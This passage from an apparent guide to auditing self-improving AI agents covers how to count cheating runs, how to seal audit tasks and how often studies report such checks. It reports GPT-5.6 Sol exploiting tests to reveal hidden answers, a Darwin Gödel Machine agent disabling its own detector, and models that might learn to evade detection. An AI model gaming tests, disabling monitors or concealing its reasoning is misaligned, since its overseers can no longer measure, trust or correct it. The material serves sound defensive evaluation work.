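Finding no exploits among 30 solutions doesn't prove that there are none, because the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A rollback also requires choosing a version. The audit can't show which of the versions from rounds 2 to 5 is best, so round 3's 51% is not a good reason to pick it. Round 2 is a more sensible choice because it contains the fewest changes for engineers to review and maintain. Chen and colleagues report that in RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for agents that improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. Some of those best scores were probably lucky, but the figure is a good reason to store every promoted version.

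*SAHOO* (2026), a framework of safeguards for self-improving systems, proposes a numerical rule for the same decision. The rule divides the latest change in quality by the latest change in drift, a measure of how far the system has moved in meaning, wording, structure and distribution. A high ratio is a reason to continue, and a low or negative one is a reason to stop or roll back.

The rule's result depends on which score the company uses to measure quality. Suppose drift in the invented example grows by 0.1 a round. In round 5, the development score gives a ratio of 4 / 0.1 = 40, so the company would continue, but the audit score gives −1 / 0.1 = −10, so it would stop. Since a change of −1 point is well within the audit's error, the ratio needs an error margin before it can justify a rollback.

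### Scores from runs that cheat

If an agent cheats on some audit tasks, the company must decide how to count those runs. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

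| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The strictest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The most lenient would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three robust. It used other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

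Counting cheating as failure measures what the agent achieves within the rules, but it can understate ability, since an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the scorer accepts the result. Discarding the runs where the agent cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If agents cheat mainly on tasks they find hard, the remaining results also overstate their ability.

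The choice affects gains as well as levels. In another invented example, the bug-fixing company audits two versions on 500 tasks, with one run per task.

| Version | Honest solutions | Detected cheating | Cheating counts as failure | Discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 10 | 40.0% | 40.8% | 42.0% |
| New | 220 | 40 | 44.0% | 47.8% | 52.0% |
| Gain in points | | | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

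The company should base promotions on the strict figure, so that cheating never helps a candidate, and publish all three figures with the number of cheating runs. It should also state the denominator of its hacking rate, since the new version cheated in 8% of all runs but in 15% of the runs that the scorer would have passed.

Even the strict score counts undetected cheating as success. The company can estimate how much cheating the reviewers miss by planting known exploits among the runs they inspect. If the reviewers catch 80% of the planted exploits, the 40 detected cases suggest about 50 in all. The other 10 are among the 220 apparently honest solutions, so the strict score should be about 42%.

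### Keeping the dashboard from becoming the target

Any measure that influences which versions the company promotes also helps shape the agent, even one added as a safeguard. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates exploit the tests and a detector catches 8 of them. Rejecting those 8 is clearly right, but the other 2 use exploits that the detector misses. If later versions inherit those exploits, the measured hacking rate stays at zero while the true rate rises.

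METR similarly could become more worried if future AI models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It was reassured that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, because such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions. The bug-fixing company therefore needs a second check on hacking that is never used to decide which candidates survive, such as a monthly review by engineers.

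The most basic precaution is sealing the audit tasks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes keeping the evaluator, hidden tasks, audit log and rollback controls under a separate administrative account that the agent can't write to. The system rejects a proposed change if the evaluator is uncertain or the log is incomplete. The paper reports no experiments, but this separation would have stopped the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled its own detector.

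Yang also requires a sufficient gain on held-out tasks before promotion. That is a sound rule, but tasks used to decide promotions are no longer held out, however well the company hides them. The company needs a separate set of tasks for the audit.

When a hidden test decides promotions, the improver should learn only whether the company accepted or rejected its change. REUSE, by Sun and colleagues, works this way and also keeps a running total of the gains it can certify, which the improver never sees. People can leak information too. An engineer who reads failed audit tasks during an inspection and then suggests a fix has used those tasks for development, so the company should retire them from the audit.

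Refreshing the tasks limits the damage from unnoticed leaks. The company can introduce a new batch of 500 every few months and move the old batch into the development set. A new batch may be easier or harder than the last, so the company should run both version 0 and the current version on it and compare gains instead of raw scores. Sun and colleagues leave refreshed sets to future work, so their guarantee doesn't yet cover this arrangement.

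The automatic promotion rule should leave out some measures, and the best one to leave out is the outcome in use. Chen and colleagues cite A-Evolve-Training, a system that used a public leaderboard to guide its changes. The score it was optimising reached new highs, but its results on the external target did not improve.

### How acting on an audit uses it up

An audit is useless if nobody acts on it. If it shows that gains have stopped and the company carries on regardless, the money spent on the audit is wasted. The rules above do let the company stop a run based on the audit. But each time the company acts on a result, later versions of the agent depend a little on the audit tasks.

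Suppose the audit gives only a yes or no each time, and the improver learns nothing else about it. After one decision, the company could be auditing either of two later versions, depending on the answer. After k decisions there are up to 2ᵏ possibilities, and the score has to be reliable for all of them. A standard inequality for averages then gives a margin of error that holds with at least 95% probability:

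margin = √((k × ln 2 + ln 40) / (2 × number of tasks))

With 500 tasks, the margin of error is 6.1 points before any decisions, 8.5 after five and 13.2 after 20. Keeping it at 6.1 points after 20 decisions would take about 2,400 tasks. The starting margin is wider than the usual 4.4 points because the inequality covers the worst case, and actual loops often do less damage.

Using an audit to choose among versions uses it up faster than using it to decide whether to stop, because a choice among many versions can reveal more than a yes or no. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which selecting versions by their test scores would have raised a baseline method's result from 46.0% to 49.0% in one case and from 29.0% to 32.5% in another. Some of the gain may come from better versions, but the test used to select them can't show how much.

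The company can therefore limit how many decisions it bases on each batch of tasks. If it has 1,500 spare tasks, it could divide them into three batches of 500. It would use the first for regular audits, which could lead it to pause the loop. It would open the second only after a pause, to check the first batch's results. In the worked example, running versions 0, 2 and 5 on the second batch would cost $3,000 and show whether the gain up to round 2 was real and whether the later rounds added anything. The company would save the third batch for its most important decision, whether to release a final version, and use it only once.

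### How often published studies take these measures

Few published studies report enough to fill in such a dashboard. The best evidence for this is the October 2026 census by Chen and colleagues. They found 173 papers, then excluded 49 based on the title and abstract and another 10 after reading the full text. The remaining 114 each ran a self-improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Ninety of these called their own system recursively self-improving, and the census's main rates are for those 90.

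| Practice | Studies | Share of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the product on tasks unused for any selection | 54 | 60% |
| Gave some estimate of uncertainty for the main result | 46 | 51% |
| Audited across rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43% |
| Compared the loop with another method on an equal budget | 33 | 37% |
| Audited two or more runs of the whole loop | 20 | 22% |
| Reported development and audit scores for the same rounds | 10 | 11% |

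Only one study in nine published the two columns of scores that the worked example depends on. Six studies combined audits across rounds, audits of repeat runs, and a comparison on an equal budget.

An AI assistant did most of the coding. It read each paper in full and proposed 30 codes with supporting passages. To check its work, a human independently coded a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who didn't know which code came from whom, settled each disagreement and sided with the human in 174 cases. By that standard, the assistant's first pass was wrong on about 19% of these codes.

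That isn't the error rate of the published figures, because the researchers clarified their rules and had the affected items coded again. But no person individually checked most of the final codes. Some items were also much easier to code than others. The assistant and the human agreed about audited repeat runs in 97% of the sampled studies, but they agreed about whether test tasks had been used for selection in only 67%. The 22% figure is therefore more reliable than the 60% figure, although both were lower in the human-checked sample, which included only 22 of the 90 studies.

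Testing practice may be improving. In the census, 66% of studies posted from September 2026 onwards tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, compared with 46% of earlier studies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 40 percentage points, so the data so far are consistent with either a large improvement or none.
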